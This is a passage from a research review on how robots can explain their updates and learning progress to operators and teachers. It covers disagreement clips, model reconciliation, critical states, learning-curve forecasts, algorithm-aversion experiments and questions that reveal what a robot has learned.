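Suppose the old parcel robot lifts a plain box straight up and the new one tilts it first. Both end with the box in the crate, which each version rates at 0.9. Adding the two ratings gives each outcome a value of 1.8, so the importance, which is the difference between the values, is 0. With a dark-taped box, the old version again gets the box into the crate, for a value of 1.8, but the new one leaves it on the floor, which each version rates at 0.1. The importance is $1.8 - 0.2 = 1.6$, and this disagreement goes near the top of the list. The algorithm then takes the five highest-scoring disagreements, skipping any that overlap too much with one it has already chosen.

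Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 online participants, who compared pairs of agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river, and chose the better player. The best of the three agents averaged 110,000 points. One that saw oncoming cars less well averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. Participants who watched disagreement clips chose correctly more often than those who watched a separate summary of each agent, and the difference was statistically significant for all three pairs. Some people who saw the separate summaries thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect this came from a single clip in which its frog hopped back and forth between logs.

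In a second experiment, 45 people compared simulated cars with different driving habits and judged, for example, which of two cars gave higher priority to keeping its distance. People judged one comparison more accurately with disagreement clips, but mostly because the separate summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On another question they were somewhat less accurate with disagreement clips, though the difference could be chance. Those clips showed a car with no traffic in its lane, so it drove fast and seemed not to prioritize distance. People were no more confident or satisfied with one kind of summary than with the other.

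The Frogger result is encouraging, but part of the benefit of disagreement clips may come from showing both agents on screen at once. Participants had no experience with either agent and only had to say which was better, whereas the packer already knows the old robot and needs to know which boxes to watch.

A developer would also have to adapt the method for a physical robot. Two versions of a robot arm will almost never move in exactly the same way, so the algorithm would need a threshold for what counts as a disagreement. The scores also depend on the agents' estimates of how things will go, which a policy trained only by copying demonstrations doesn't produce.

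### Changes in what the robot prefers

Sometimes an update changes a robot's habits without making it better or worse at its job. A delivery robot might start taking corners faster and passing closer to people. Gajcin and colleagues developed a way to separate such differences in preference from differences in ability. It collects disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir's algorithm, then keeps a disagreement only if it meets three conditions:

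- Both agents are confident in their choice.
- They rate the situation they started from about equally.
- Each is about as satisfied with where it ends up as the other is with its own outcome.

Gajcin and colleagues compared a cautious car, which slowed down and merged behind another vehicle, with cars trained to give increasing priority to making progress. The car that gave progress the least priority also merged behind, and none of its 1,490 disagreements with the cautious car counted as differences in preference. The others all merged in front. The car that gave progress the most priority disagreed with the cautious car 2,756 times, and 927 of those disagreements counted as differences in preference. None did when the comparison was between two equally trained cars with the same goals, or between a trained car and a barely trained one.

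The method then describes where each agent prefers to end up. For the cautious car, the description lists smaller values for its two position coordinates, its heading and its speed, and a larger value for its steering angle. Someone would have to translate this into "slower and further back" before most operators could use it. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the descriptions on people.

This filter discards changes in ability, the changes the packer most needs to know about. It also relies on each agent's estimates of its own outcome. If a new version cuts in front of people and its estimates don't reflect the danger, the filter could present this fault as a difference in preference.

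### Corrections to the operator's model

Videos of disagreements are the same for everyone, but a robot could instead work out what a particular operator has got wrong and correct only the mistakes that matter now. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed this in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) for robots that plan with written rules. In their method, the robot compares its own model of the task, including the rules for its actions, with the operator's. If its plan is the best one under its own model but not under the operator's, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections to the operator's model that would make the plan the best one there too.

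In symbols, let $\pi$ be the robot's plan, $\mathcal{M}^H$ the operator's model and $\mathcal{E}$ a set of corrections to it, all of them true of the robot. Let $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ be the operator's model after the corrections, and $C(\pi, \widehat{\mathcal{M}})$ the cost of the plan under it. The robot needs the smallest $\mathcal{E}$ for which

$$C(\pi, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi', \widehat{\mathcal{M}})$$

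so that the operator can't think of a cheaper plan.

Imagine a hospital delivery robot that has changed in three ways since its operator last used it:

| | What the operator believes | What is now true |
|---|---|---|
| Service lift | The robot can take a trolley in it. | It can't take a trolley in it. |
| Battery | It recharges when the charge falls to 20%. | It recharges when the charge falls to 40%. |
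| Pharmacy door | Someone has to open it for the robot. | The robot can open it. |

Today the robot has to take a linen trolley to the second floor, and its battery is at 80%. The trip takes 4 minutes by the service lift and 9 by the main lift. The robot heads for the main lift, which looks to the operator like a waste of 5 minutes. Telling her about the battery or the pharmacy door wouldn't help, because she would still think the robot could take the 4-minute route. The shortest explanation is that it can't take a trolley in the service lift, since knowing this is enough for her to see that 9 minutes is the best it can do.

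She still doesn't know about the other two changes. If she sends the robot on an urgent errand tomorrow with its battery at 30%, it will recharge first. She may also keep sending a porter to the pharmacy because she thinks the robot can't get in, and then the robot never makes a plan that would reveal the improvement. Model reconciliation explains plans the robot has already made, so it helps little when an operator is deciding which jobs to give it.

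A minimal explanation can also stop working when the operator learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. The operator expects it to pick up a block and drive off. If she learns that it must tuck its arm first, its plan makes sense to her. But if she later learns that it must also lower its torso, and doesn't know that tucking the arm does this automatically, she will expect a separate step and the plan will look wrong again. The robot can avoid this by telling her instead that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan will then make sense whatever else she learns about the robot. Longer explanations like this are probably safer for a learning robot, whose operator will receive many corrections over time.

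How much the robot can leave out depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues randomly removed parts of the human's model in standard planning problems. In their four rover problems, one or two of the ten corrections were enough, but in most of the logistics problems the robot had to give at least four of the five. Finding the smallest set of corrections can also be slow. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

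In their follow-up, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied how people give and receive such explanations. Participants played the robot in a mock search-and-rescue mission where rubble had made their partner's map out of date, and they corrected the map to justify a route. The 12 people who could add as many corrections as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. A separate group of 10, asked to be as brief as possible, mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that was enough to justify the route. In both groups, more people thought the corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient, and some added written notes comparing the route with other routes.

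Another 27 people played the human commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best possible or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. Chakraborti and colleagues don't report how well people would have judged the same routes without one, so the study shows that people can follow such explanations but not how much the explanations help. When the route was already the best one on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

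A robot can avoid explaining by doing what the operator expects, but its plan may then have a higher cost. In the rescue game, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Plans that already made sense on the human's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction on average. These averages come from different sets of problems, so the comparison is rough.

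The biggest obstacle in practice is knowing what the operator believes. In the rescue game, this was known because the researchers had drawn both maps. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes the original method as assuming a known user model. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) found that designers of other systems that try to correct people's understanding of a task make a similar assumption, that the system's picture of a person's beliefs is accurate.

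After an update, a developer could use the old version's rules to approximate the operator's beliefs and get the new rules from differential assessment. This might work for an experienced operator, but not for one who never learned the old rules properly. The original method also assumes that the operator can find the best plan under any set of rules, which few people could do for a complicated job.

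### Situations in which the choice matters most

A developer who doesn't know what the operator believes can still choose examples that would teach almost anyone something. Huang (2019) argues in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* that a passenger might need hours or days to learn how a self-driving car drives, because what they learn depends on which situations happen to come up. Well-chosen examples could shorten this time.

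Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people a robot's critical states, which are the situations where most actions would turn out much worse than the best one. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the policy's estimate of how well things will go if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $|A|$ be the number of possible actions. A situation is critical if

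$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where the developer chooses the threshold $t$. Suppose a car has five options when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and it rates one at 0.9 and the others at 0.1. The average is 0.26, so the difference is 0.64. On an empty road it might rate all five at 0.9, and the difference is 0.

In their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 moments of each policy's driving and kept the most critical tenth. They sorted these into ten groups of similar situations and showed people the most critical moment from each group. The 60 participants compared two simulated cars, one of which had trained for less time and couldn't handle a few simple traffic situations. The two were hard to tell apart by overall performance, since the better car crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one crashed once every 640.

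People who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse car than from the better one. People who watched a minute of ordinary driving or saw randomly chosen situations showed no such difference. But those who saw critical states were also less inclined than the others to take over from either car, including the worse one. They also rated the better car as more trustworthy, but the difference was not significant.

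An earlier experiment with the video game Pong shows a weakness of the method. Huang and colleagues gave 72 people different sets of critical states, some containing a deliberate fault. Trust fell sharply when the policy made a wrong move in one of the states. When a state was missing because the policy hadn't identified an important situation as critical, trust ratings didn't fall significantly, and people were only slightly more inclined to take over. It is much harder to notice that none of ten pictures shows a child stepping into the road than to see that a robot is doing something wrong.

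After an update, the developer can check how critical the new version rates the old version's critical states. This is a partial solution, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. If the old parcel robot rated a hand on the belt as critical and the new one rates every movement in that situation about the same, the software can flag the change without anyone having to notice a gap. The check won't find dangers that neither version rated as critical.

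### Putting the examples in order

The order and arrangement of examples also affect what people learn. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (Booth, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses two theories from education and psychology to review 35 papers.

According to analogical transfer theory, people understand something new by comparing it with something familiar. They are bad at recalling a suitable comparison, so an interface should provide one. For the packer returning from a month's leave, the interface should play clips of the old and new robots side by side so that she doesn't have to rely on her memory. Amitai and Amir's clips already allow this kind of comparison because they show two agents starting from the same situation.

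Variation theory says that people discover which feature matters by seeing it change while everything else stays the same. Its four steps might teach the packer about dark tape as follows:

1. **Repetition:** the new robot drops the same dark-taped box several times.
2. **Contrast:** it handles the same box with dark tape, with clear tape and with no tape.
3. **Generalisation:** it drops dark-taped boxes of various sizes and colours.
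4. **Fusion:** everything varies, as it would on a normal shift.

The clear-taped box is a negative example, a case that falls just outside the rule. Without it, the packer might decide that the robot drops every taped box and start moving them all by hand. The third step prevents the packer from making the rule too narrow, such as by thinking that the robot drops only small dark-taped boxes.

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from classrooms. Mathematics students, for instance, learned more from comparing examples side by side than from seeing them one after another. In an earlier workshop paper, *How to Understand Your Robot*, Booth and colleagues found that none of 40 robot-teaching systems followed the recommended sequence, so its value for robots was untested. The sequence also requires someone to know that dark tape is the problem. A developer who has only a list of dropped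 boxes must first find out what the boxes have in common.

### How a selection can mislead

Each method can leave out something important, and what it leaves out depends on the information it uses.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it assumes about the operator | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement clips | Both versions, their estimates of how things will go, and a simulator | Nothing specific | Situations the simulation never reaches, and harm that neither version anticipates |
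| Preference comparison | The same | Nothing specific | Changes in ability |
| Model reconciliation | Readable rules for the robot | Their beliefs about the robot are known | Changes that don't affect the current plan |
| Critical states | Recorded runs and one version's estimates | They know the task well enough to spot errors and gaps | Dangers that the policy doesn't recognise |
| Ordered examples | The feature that explains each change | They can learn the feature from the examples | Changes nobody has traced to a feature |

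Rare hazards are easy to miss even with a good scoring rule. Amitai and Amir's algorithm ran ten simulations for each leader, 20 in total. If a dangerous disagreement comes up in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing it in 20 runs is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The developer would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. Starting some simulations from staged hazards, such as a hand on the belt, is usually quicker, but it covers only hazards that someone has thought of.

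A selection can also unintentionally make the new version look better than it is. If a comparison finds 40 improvements and 10 lost capabilities, and the developer shows the operator five of these changes at random, there is a 31% chance that all five are improvements. Ranking by importance doesn't prevent this, because the score doesn't depend on whether the new version did better or worse. Operators who expect every update to be an improvement may not question such a selection. The developer can rank losses and improvements separately, show some of each, and state how many changes the selection omits.

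Showing people only failures can mislead them too, because five clips of dropped boxes could make them think the robot drops most of what it handles. A number beside each clip would help, such as "the robot now drops nearly all dark-taped boxes, which are about 10 parcels in 100". Task-specific success rates helped people in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues.

Chakraborti and colleagues warn that a robot could deceive its operator if its designers dropped the requirement that its corrections be true. But even true corrections can leave people in danger, because the robot gives only those it needs to justify its plan. The search that selects these corrections can prioritize some over others, but it will still omit a warning unrelated to that plan. If an update means that a robot no longer stops reliably for a person behind it, the developer has to tell every operator, whatever the robot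 is doing.

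## Describing the course of improvement and what people expect of it

Clips, corrections and critical states show an operator how the robot behaves now. The parcel robot's shift manager also has to decide how many packers to book for next month, so she needs to estimate how well the robot will work by then.

Suppose the robot learns to handle shiny bags gradually, without a single large update. A report of what changed might read, "After its first 100 bags the robot was dropping 40% of them, and after 400 it drops 20%." The manager can check this by testing the robot. An account of where its performance is heading adds a forecast, such as "it will probably drop about 15% after 700". The forecast can turn out wrong even if both measurements were right. (Some designs for operators' displays treat projection as a level of transparency in its own right.)

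### What two measurements leave open

People usually draw an improvement trajectory as a learning curve, a graph of performance against experience. With only two measurements, the manager could draw many different curves. The simplest is a straight line. The drop rate fell by 20 percentage points over 300 bags, so another 300 bags should bring it to zero. But the drop rate after $n$ bags might instead follow

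$$f(n) = \frac{4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which also gives 40% at 100 bags and 20% at 400, but about 15% at 700. A third rule levels off at 13% however long the robot practises.

| Rule | 100 bags | 400 bags | 700 bags | 1,600 bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40% | 20% | 0% | Below zero, which is impossible |
| $4/\sqrt{n}$ | 40% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| $0.133 + 26.7/n$ | 40% | 20% | 17% | 15% |

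All three rules fit the measurements perfectly, but that isn't evidence for any of them. Each comes from a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which are enough to match two points.

A third measurement would help more at 700 bags than at 250. At 250 bags, the straight line predicts 30% and the square-root curve 25%. Telling those apart would take roughly 700 attempts, and the robot would have learned more by then. At 700 bags, 20 attempts are nearly enough, because if the square-root curve is right, there is only a 4% chance that the robot drops none of them. But the manager needed the forecast before then. A developer who has watched similar robots learn the same job can at least say which shape their curves took.

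An uncertainty range would show the manager how little she can conclude from the two measurements. Suppose the robot dropped 20 of 50 bags in the first measurement and 10 of 50 in the second. The 95% ranges for the drop rate are then roughly 26 to 54% and 9 to 31%. If she carries that uncertainty forward to 700 bags, the straight line predicts a rate of 0 to 26%, and a curve of the form $a/n^b$, the family that includes $4/\sqrt{n}$, predicts 7 to 33%. These ranges mostly overlap, even though the original forecasts looked very different.

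Each of these ranges assumes that its rule is correct, so if the developer shows only the straight line with its range, the manager will still be too confident. A more honest forecast would run from zero to about a third, and seeing it, she would probably keep the packer on.

### Plateaus, setbacks and forgetting

Learning curves tend to flatten. A robot gets the most practice at common problems, so the failures that remain come increasingly from rare situations. Some failures also have causes that practice can't remove, such as a gripper too small for the largest bags. Even after the curve flattens, the robot may improve again if it gets new training data or a repair, or if it discovers a better routine.

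A drop in performance is just as hard to interpret, because it may be temporary or lasting. The box-assembling robot at Physical Intelligence slowed after one round of retraining, then doubled its throughput in the next. *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?* (Smaldino, 2018) describes a simulated robot whose performance fell and never recovered. It earned points for driving forward in a small arena and for turning away from the edge. Over 502 moves it went through eight policies, and its total reward rose until the sixth. Then it learned to turn left at one kind of edge contact instead of turning around. The left turn earned one more point immediately, but turning around had set up long straight runs worth up to ten points. The learning method used only the immediate reward, so the robot kept the left turn.

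The robot also became harder to predict. Smaldino measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the robot makes move $x$. A robot that always makes the same move scores 0, and one that chooses evenly among five moves scores about 2.3. The score for the robot's moves fell during early learning and rose again when it adopted the left turn. This was one run of a very simple learner, but it shows that an operator can't assume more practice will make a robot either better or more predictable.

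Forgetting happens because a neural network stores many skills in the same parameters. Training on bags changes those parameters to reduce mistakes on bags. Unless the training also includes boxes, nothing prevents it from changing parameters the robot needs to handle boxes. Developers can limit this by mixing in old examples, though the robots described earlier still lost some skills after training on broad data.

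Forgetting can look like a plateau on a curve that combines several jobs. If bags make up 10% of parcels and their drop rate falls from 40% to 20%, the overall drop rate falls by 2 points. If the robot meanwhile starts dropping 2% of the boxes, which make up the other 90%, the overall rate rises by 1.8 points. The combined curve is almost flat, so the manager may think the robot has stopped learning.

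Separate curves for each job would avoid this, but operators will still have to guess about jobs that have no curve. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes how people make such guesses. One participant who had seen a robot move a plastic bottle trusted it to move a can because the shapes were similar. Another thought that a robot that couldn't get round a stationary object wouldn't manage to follow a moving one. These guesses would be sensible about a person, but a learning robot's progress may not carry over between jobs in the same way. Practice with bottles might not help with cans if the robot has trouble with reflective metal. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, one participant said they would disregard success data from a task that wasn't similar enough and "just use my gut".

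### Whether people think machines can learn

People also have beliefs about whether a machine can improve at all. Several experiments have studied these beliefs as a possible cause of algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid a program's advice even when it is better than a person's. Participants were given advice from software or descriptions of AI systems, and none worked with a robot.

*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven studies with about 2,500 online participants in total. The first two tested whether people think algorithms learn less well than humans. In one, 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 and the algorithm's at 4.48, a difference of about one standard deviation.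 They also trusted the psychologist more, but by a smaller margin (4.99 against 4.62).

The other five studies gave some participants a sign that the algorithm could learn. In three of the comparisons below, the sign was a record of past improvement, such as 60% correct, then 70%, then 80%. In the other two, it was the name "machine learning algorithm", with a short explanation in the dating study but not in the art-quality study.

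| What people judged | Participants in the study | Sign of learning | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in personality judgements (1 to 7) | 400 | Record | 4.48 | 5.00 |
| Share choosing the algorithm over a psychologist | 300 | Record | 50.5% | 66.3% |
| Trust in dating recommendations (1 to 7) | 400 | Name and explanation | 4.47 | 5.05 |
| Share choosing the algorithm over their own judgement of art | 200 | Name only | 43.6% | 66.7% |
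| Preference for an algorithm that selects art (0 to 100) | 800 | Record | 41.0 | 47.7 |

The differences on the three rating scales are about a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. A record of improvement did not clearly change how people rated human experts, presumably because they already expected humans to learn.

Some of this extra reliance may have been reasonable. The personality algorithm was listed as 60% accurate for its first 3 months, 70% for its first 6 months and 80% for its first year. Read literally, these figures are cumulative, so if the number of cases was the same each month, the algorithm must have been right 80% of the time in months 4 to 6 and 90% in months 7 to 12. It would then be more accurate by now than an algorithm that had been right 80% of the time throughout. The last study in the table gave separate figures for each year, which rose from 55% to 65%,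 and found the smallest effect.

Participants' response to the name alone is harder to justify. The share who chose the algorithm rose by 23 percentage points when it was called "machine learning", although the name gave them no information about its accuracy. The term describes how a developer built a program, and a program built that way may have stopped learning long ago.

An earlier experiment let people watch the improvement happen. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, asked 452 online participants to predict how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day. They made eight practice forecasts and a ninth that affected their pay. For the ninth, everyone made a forecast, saw an adviser's, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

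$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised forecast} - \text{first forecast}}{\text{adviser's forecast} - \text{first forecast}}$$

Someone who first says 5,000, hears 5,600 and settles on 5,300 has a weight of 0.5, or 50%.

The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software". Some participants did not encounter it until the ninth forecast, while others saw its advice and errors in every practice round. In the second group, the adviser's error stayed around 5.5% for some participants and fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, 6.2% and finally 4.5% for the rest.

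| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen, not learning | Seen, learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

People gave the software much less weight after watching it make errors, unless they had also watched it improve. The learning software had a larger average error in the practice rounds than the other version (6.3% against 5.5%), and both had the same error in the eighth round. Relying more on the learning software for the ninth forecast was still reasonable, because its errors had shrunk steadily while the other version's had fluctuated. But the experiment stopped there, and a person who expected the early rate of improvement to continue would soon have been disappointed, because a straight line through the errors in the first two rounds reaches zero before the fourth.

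*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) compared steady with improving performance in a pilot and four experiments with 905 people in total. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend a human or an AI system for a job such as sales, law or tattoo design. The improving candidate always ended at the same level as the steady one. Across three of the experiments combined, the preference for humans was 0.79 points smaller on a ten-point scale when performance was improving than when it was steady (95% range 0.29 to 1.28). In the remaining experiment, 52 people rated only humans, and they attributed performance more to learned skill when it was improving than when it was steady.

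The preference for humans over AI can shrink because people rate humans lower, not only because they rate the AI higher. In the experiment that used graphs for four kinds of job, the averages imply that improvement raised the AI's rating by about 0.9 points and a human's by 0.2. In the last and largest experiment, which covered only tattoo design, improvement raised the AI's rating by about 0.4 points and lowered a human's by about 0.75, so most of the change came from lower ratings of humans. In the first experiment, which showed photographs of tattoos, participants preferred steady performance from both. Showing progress doesn't reliably make a system more attractive, at least when the work is permanent.

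### Whether people can predict a robot's progress

These experiments measured preference and reliance, not whether people correctly predicted how well a system would perform later. A brief search found no study that asked people to predict a learning robot's future success rate and then checked their answers, though one may exist.

*Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study, though it concerns how people judge a robot's present ability. In it, 34 people watched clips of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and one pushing a box of medicine across a table, at early, middle and late stages of training. After each clip, they estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. Their average estimates followed the real learning curves, and they correctly rated the cleaning robot as ahead early on and the other as ahead later.

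This suggests that operators can see progress when they watch it happen. However, both robots trained until they succeeded five times in a row, so nobody had to recognise a lasting plateau or guess whether a setback would pass. Participants also first read a description of each robot's goals and rewards, which few operators would have.

Two other studies address related questions. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya et al., 2024) examines whether people notice changes in a robot's reliability. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) includes a follow-up study in which ten people judged when a robot was ready to be deployed. That is a practical decision about the future, but ten people are too few to show how well operators in general would make it.

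In an online study by Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 participants watched a robot arm try to put a plastic bottle in the bin, then bet \$2 on either its next attempt or a coin toss. The researchers scored each bet by confidence, from −5 for the most confident bet on the coin to 5 for the most confident bet on the robot. Seeing the robot fail to grip the bottle lowered the average score by 3.4 points. Seeing it throw away a reusable flask instead hardly changed the average, and 42% of the people who saw this counted it as a success. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of all participants favoured the robot with at least medium confidence.

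One participant who had seen a failure and then two successes wrote that the first error "has been resolved". Participants didn't know that a person was controlling the arm remotely and that nothing had been learned. Two successes are weak evidence of learning anyway, since a robot with a constant 60% success rate will succeed twice in a row 36% of the time. The researchers had chosen every outcome in advance, so there was no true success rate to check people's bets against.

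The order of a robot's successes and failures also affects people's impressions of it. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, describe how a failure at the end of a sequence disproportionately damages a robot's reputation. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), by contrast, early successes raised trust more than later ones. *Judging Robot Ability* (2024) found that once people had a strong first impression, their stated judgements gave too much weight to new signs of competence. A learning robot often fails early and succeeds later, so an operator who saw its first week may expect too little of it, while a new colleague may expect too much.

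### Whether to show operators the robot's progress

Researchers who study algorithm aversion mostly recommend showing people that a system learns. Berger and colleagues suggest that developers emphasise this learning so that users tolerate errors, and Reich and colleagues treat the belief that algorithms can't learn as a mistake worth correcting. The case for doing so is strong when an operator watched the parcel robot drop bags in its first week and has moved them all by hand ever since, because she never sees it improve.

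An operator may start to rely on an ability the robot doesn't have yet. Just calling an algorithm "machine learning" made people choose it more often, and physical signals can be just as misleading. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020), robots that couldn't learn anything signalled engagement in various ways while a person demonstrated a skill. People's average rating of the robots' intelligence in learning ranged from 2.10 to 5.63 depending on the signals, which also raised people's expectations of the result.

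Which mistake is worse depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose the robot follows the square-root curve and, as in the Marvin game, earns 4 cents for each success and loses 16 cents for each failure. It then breaks even at a drop rate of 20%, which it reaches at 400 bags. An operator who hears after 100 bags that the robot is improving quickly, and leaves every bag to it from then on, loses about \$4 over the next 300 bags. An operator who never relies on it avoids that loss but misses out on about \$16 over the 1,200 bags after the 400th.

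In this case, staying pessimistic costs more. But if a dropped bag costs \$1.60 instead of 16 cents, the drop rate has to fall to about 2.4% before the robot is worth using. On the square-root curve, that takes about 27,000 bags. The straight-line forecast is about 660, so a manager who trusted it would remove the packer far too soon.

A display could reduce both risks by showing the robot's current success rate for the job first, and its past progress separately. Some operators would probably use the current rate correctly without much help, since five participants in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues mentioned thresholds when explaining how they used success rates. The manager could then use the forecast to decide when to test the robot again, and she would leave bags to it only once the measured rate had passed her threshold. None of the experiments on showing progress tested this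 arrangement.

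## Showing a teacher what the robot has learned

A manager can wait until the robot's measured success rate passes her threshold. A teacher needs information more often, because after each demonstration they have to decide whether to give another and what it should show. A teacher who overestimates what the robot knows will stop too early, and one who underestimates it will repeat lessons the robot no longer needs.

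Habibian and colleagues divide the ways of keeping a teacher informed into implicit and explicit communication. Communication is implicit when the teacher works out what the robot has learned by watching it act or thinking about the questions it asks. It is explicit when software extracts a signal from the learned policy, such as where its uncertainty is high, and presents it through a screen, headset or wristband.

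### What teachers learn by watching

A teacher gets some implicit information every time she takes over. If the parcel robot reaches for the smooth middle of a bag, she sees that it hasn't learned to grip the seam. When she moves the arm by hand, she may also feel it push back, which suggests that its policy still favours the old movement. The study by Hilpert and colleagues showed that watching can work fairly well.

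A teacher sees how a robot behaves only in the situations that come up. Habibian and colleagues note that people may expect a robot not to repeat a mistake once they have corrected it, but retraining a neural network on one correction doesn't guarantee this. Some methods adjust the policy in all the situations close to the corrected one, so that the robot behaves more as its teacher expects.

A teacher can see what each correction did if the robot retrains after every one, but if it retrains after 20, she can't tell which of them made the difference. Methods that need fewer corrections save her time but give her fewer chances to see how the robot is doing. If the robot decides when to ask for help, she may see only the moments when it is unsure and miss the mistakes it makes confidently.

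### Questions that show what the robot knows

Some robots learn by asking which of two movements a person prefers. The main example in *Here's What I've Learned* is a robot arm learning to put away dishes. It has already learned that it should stack them, but not how high to carry them. The question that would teach it the most compares a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and doesn't. A teacher who sees this will probably think the robot is unsure about stacking as well.

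The paper's method tries to avoid misleading questions by predicting what the teacher will conclude from each one:

1. The robot describes every movement by a few features, here the carrying height and the distance from the stack. The teacher's preferences are weights on those features. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after each answer.
2. It draws many sets of weights from this distribution, plans the best movement for each set, and records the features of those movements. Their average $\mu$ describes what the robot would do now, and their standard deviation $\sigma$ describes how unsure it is about each feature.
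3. It estimates how well each possible question $Q$ would convey this to the teacher.
4. It asks the question with the best combination of new information for the robot and accurate information for the teacher.

The third step relies on a simple model of people. It assumes that they expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. A feature that stays the same in both movements looks settled, and one that differs looks unsettled. In symbols, if $z = (\mu, \sigma)$ is what the robot has learned, and $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and spread of the features in the question, then

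$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\{-\|(\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z\|^2\}$$

Suppose the robot would always stack the dishes (distance 0, spread 0) and carry them at an average height of 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. In the misleading question, the distances are 0 and 1 and the heights are 0.1 and 0.9. The distances average 0.5 with a spread of 0.5, and the heights average 0.5 with a spread of 0.4, so the expression on the right comes to $e^{-0.51}$, or about 0.60. A better question shows two movements that both stack the dishes, at average heights of 0.2 and 0.8. Its averages and spreads match $z$ exactly, so the expression equals 1.

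In the last step, the robot chooses the question that maximises

$$I(Q) + \lambda\, b_{\mathcal{H}}(z)$$

where $I(Q)$ is the information it expects to gain from the answer, and $b_{\mathcal{H}}(z)$ is how strongly the teacher should now believe the truth about what it has learned, judging by its last few questions. The developer sets $\lambda$, and the paper recommends starting at 1. A robot that cared only about the second term could ask useless questions. For example, it might show one movement that starts low and ends high and another that does the reverse. The teacher would see that height is unsettled, but both movements have the same average height, so her answer would tell the robot nothing.

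As the robot becomes surer of the teacher's preferences, it has less to learn from any answer, so the second term automatically has more influence on which question it asks. The proof assumes that the teacher's preferences never change and that her answers always fit them.

In simulations, the robot learned about as fast from the combined questions as from purely informative ones, and the teacher learned about as much about the robot as from purely revealing ones. The second result was almost certain to be good, because the simulated teachers interpreted questions using the same model the robot used to choose them. The model therefore needed testing on real people.

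In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask questions meant to reveal what it had learned, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it understood each of three preferences. They correctly gave lower ratings to the preferences it was unsure about. Ten other people taught a Fetch robot three tasks in person, answering eight questions each time. They judged its final behaviour about equally good whether the questions were chosen only to be informative or to be both informative and revealing, but they found the second kind easier to answer and more revealing.

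A second in-person study, also with ten people, compared what they thought the robot had learned with what it had actually learned. The robot was learning which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to put it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup. After 12 purely informative questions, people gave middling ratings for how well the robot had learned all three preferences. After 12 combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup.

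This is good evidence that well-chosen questions can correct a teacher's beliefs, at least about a short list of features the researchers had already named. Ramaraj's teacher, who didn't know that the robot classified blocks only by size, had a harder problem. Large neural policies also don't come with a list of features like "height" and "shelf", so a developer would have to add one before using this method.

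### Signals for when and where to teach

A robot can also signal its uncertainty directly. Habibian and colleagues describe a 2021 system by Mullen and colleagues in which a headset showed the teacher what the robot had learned and a wristband vibrated when the robot was unsure of its next action. Another system, from 2023, wrapped inflatable sleeves around several joints of a robot arm. When the robot was unsure how to move a joint, the sleeve there inflated, so a teacher guiding the arm could feel which joint needed attention.

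To produce such a signal, the software has to estimate when the robot is unsure. In their own experiment, described below, Habibian and colleagues trained several small neural networks on the same corrections, each from a different random starting point. At every stage of the task, each network proposed the arm's next position. The robot moved to the average of these proposals, and the software counted the robot as unsure if the proposals' standard deviation was above 0.45.

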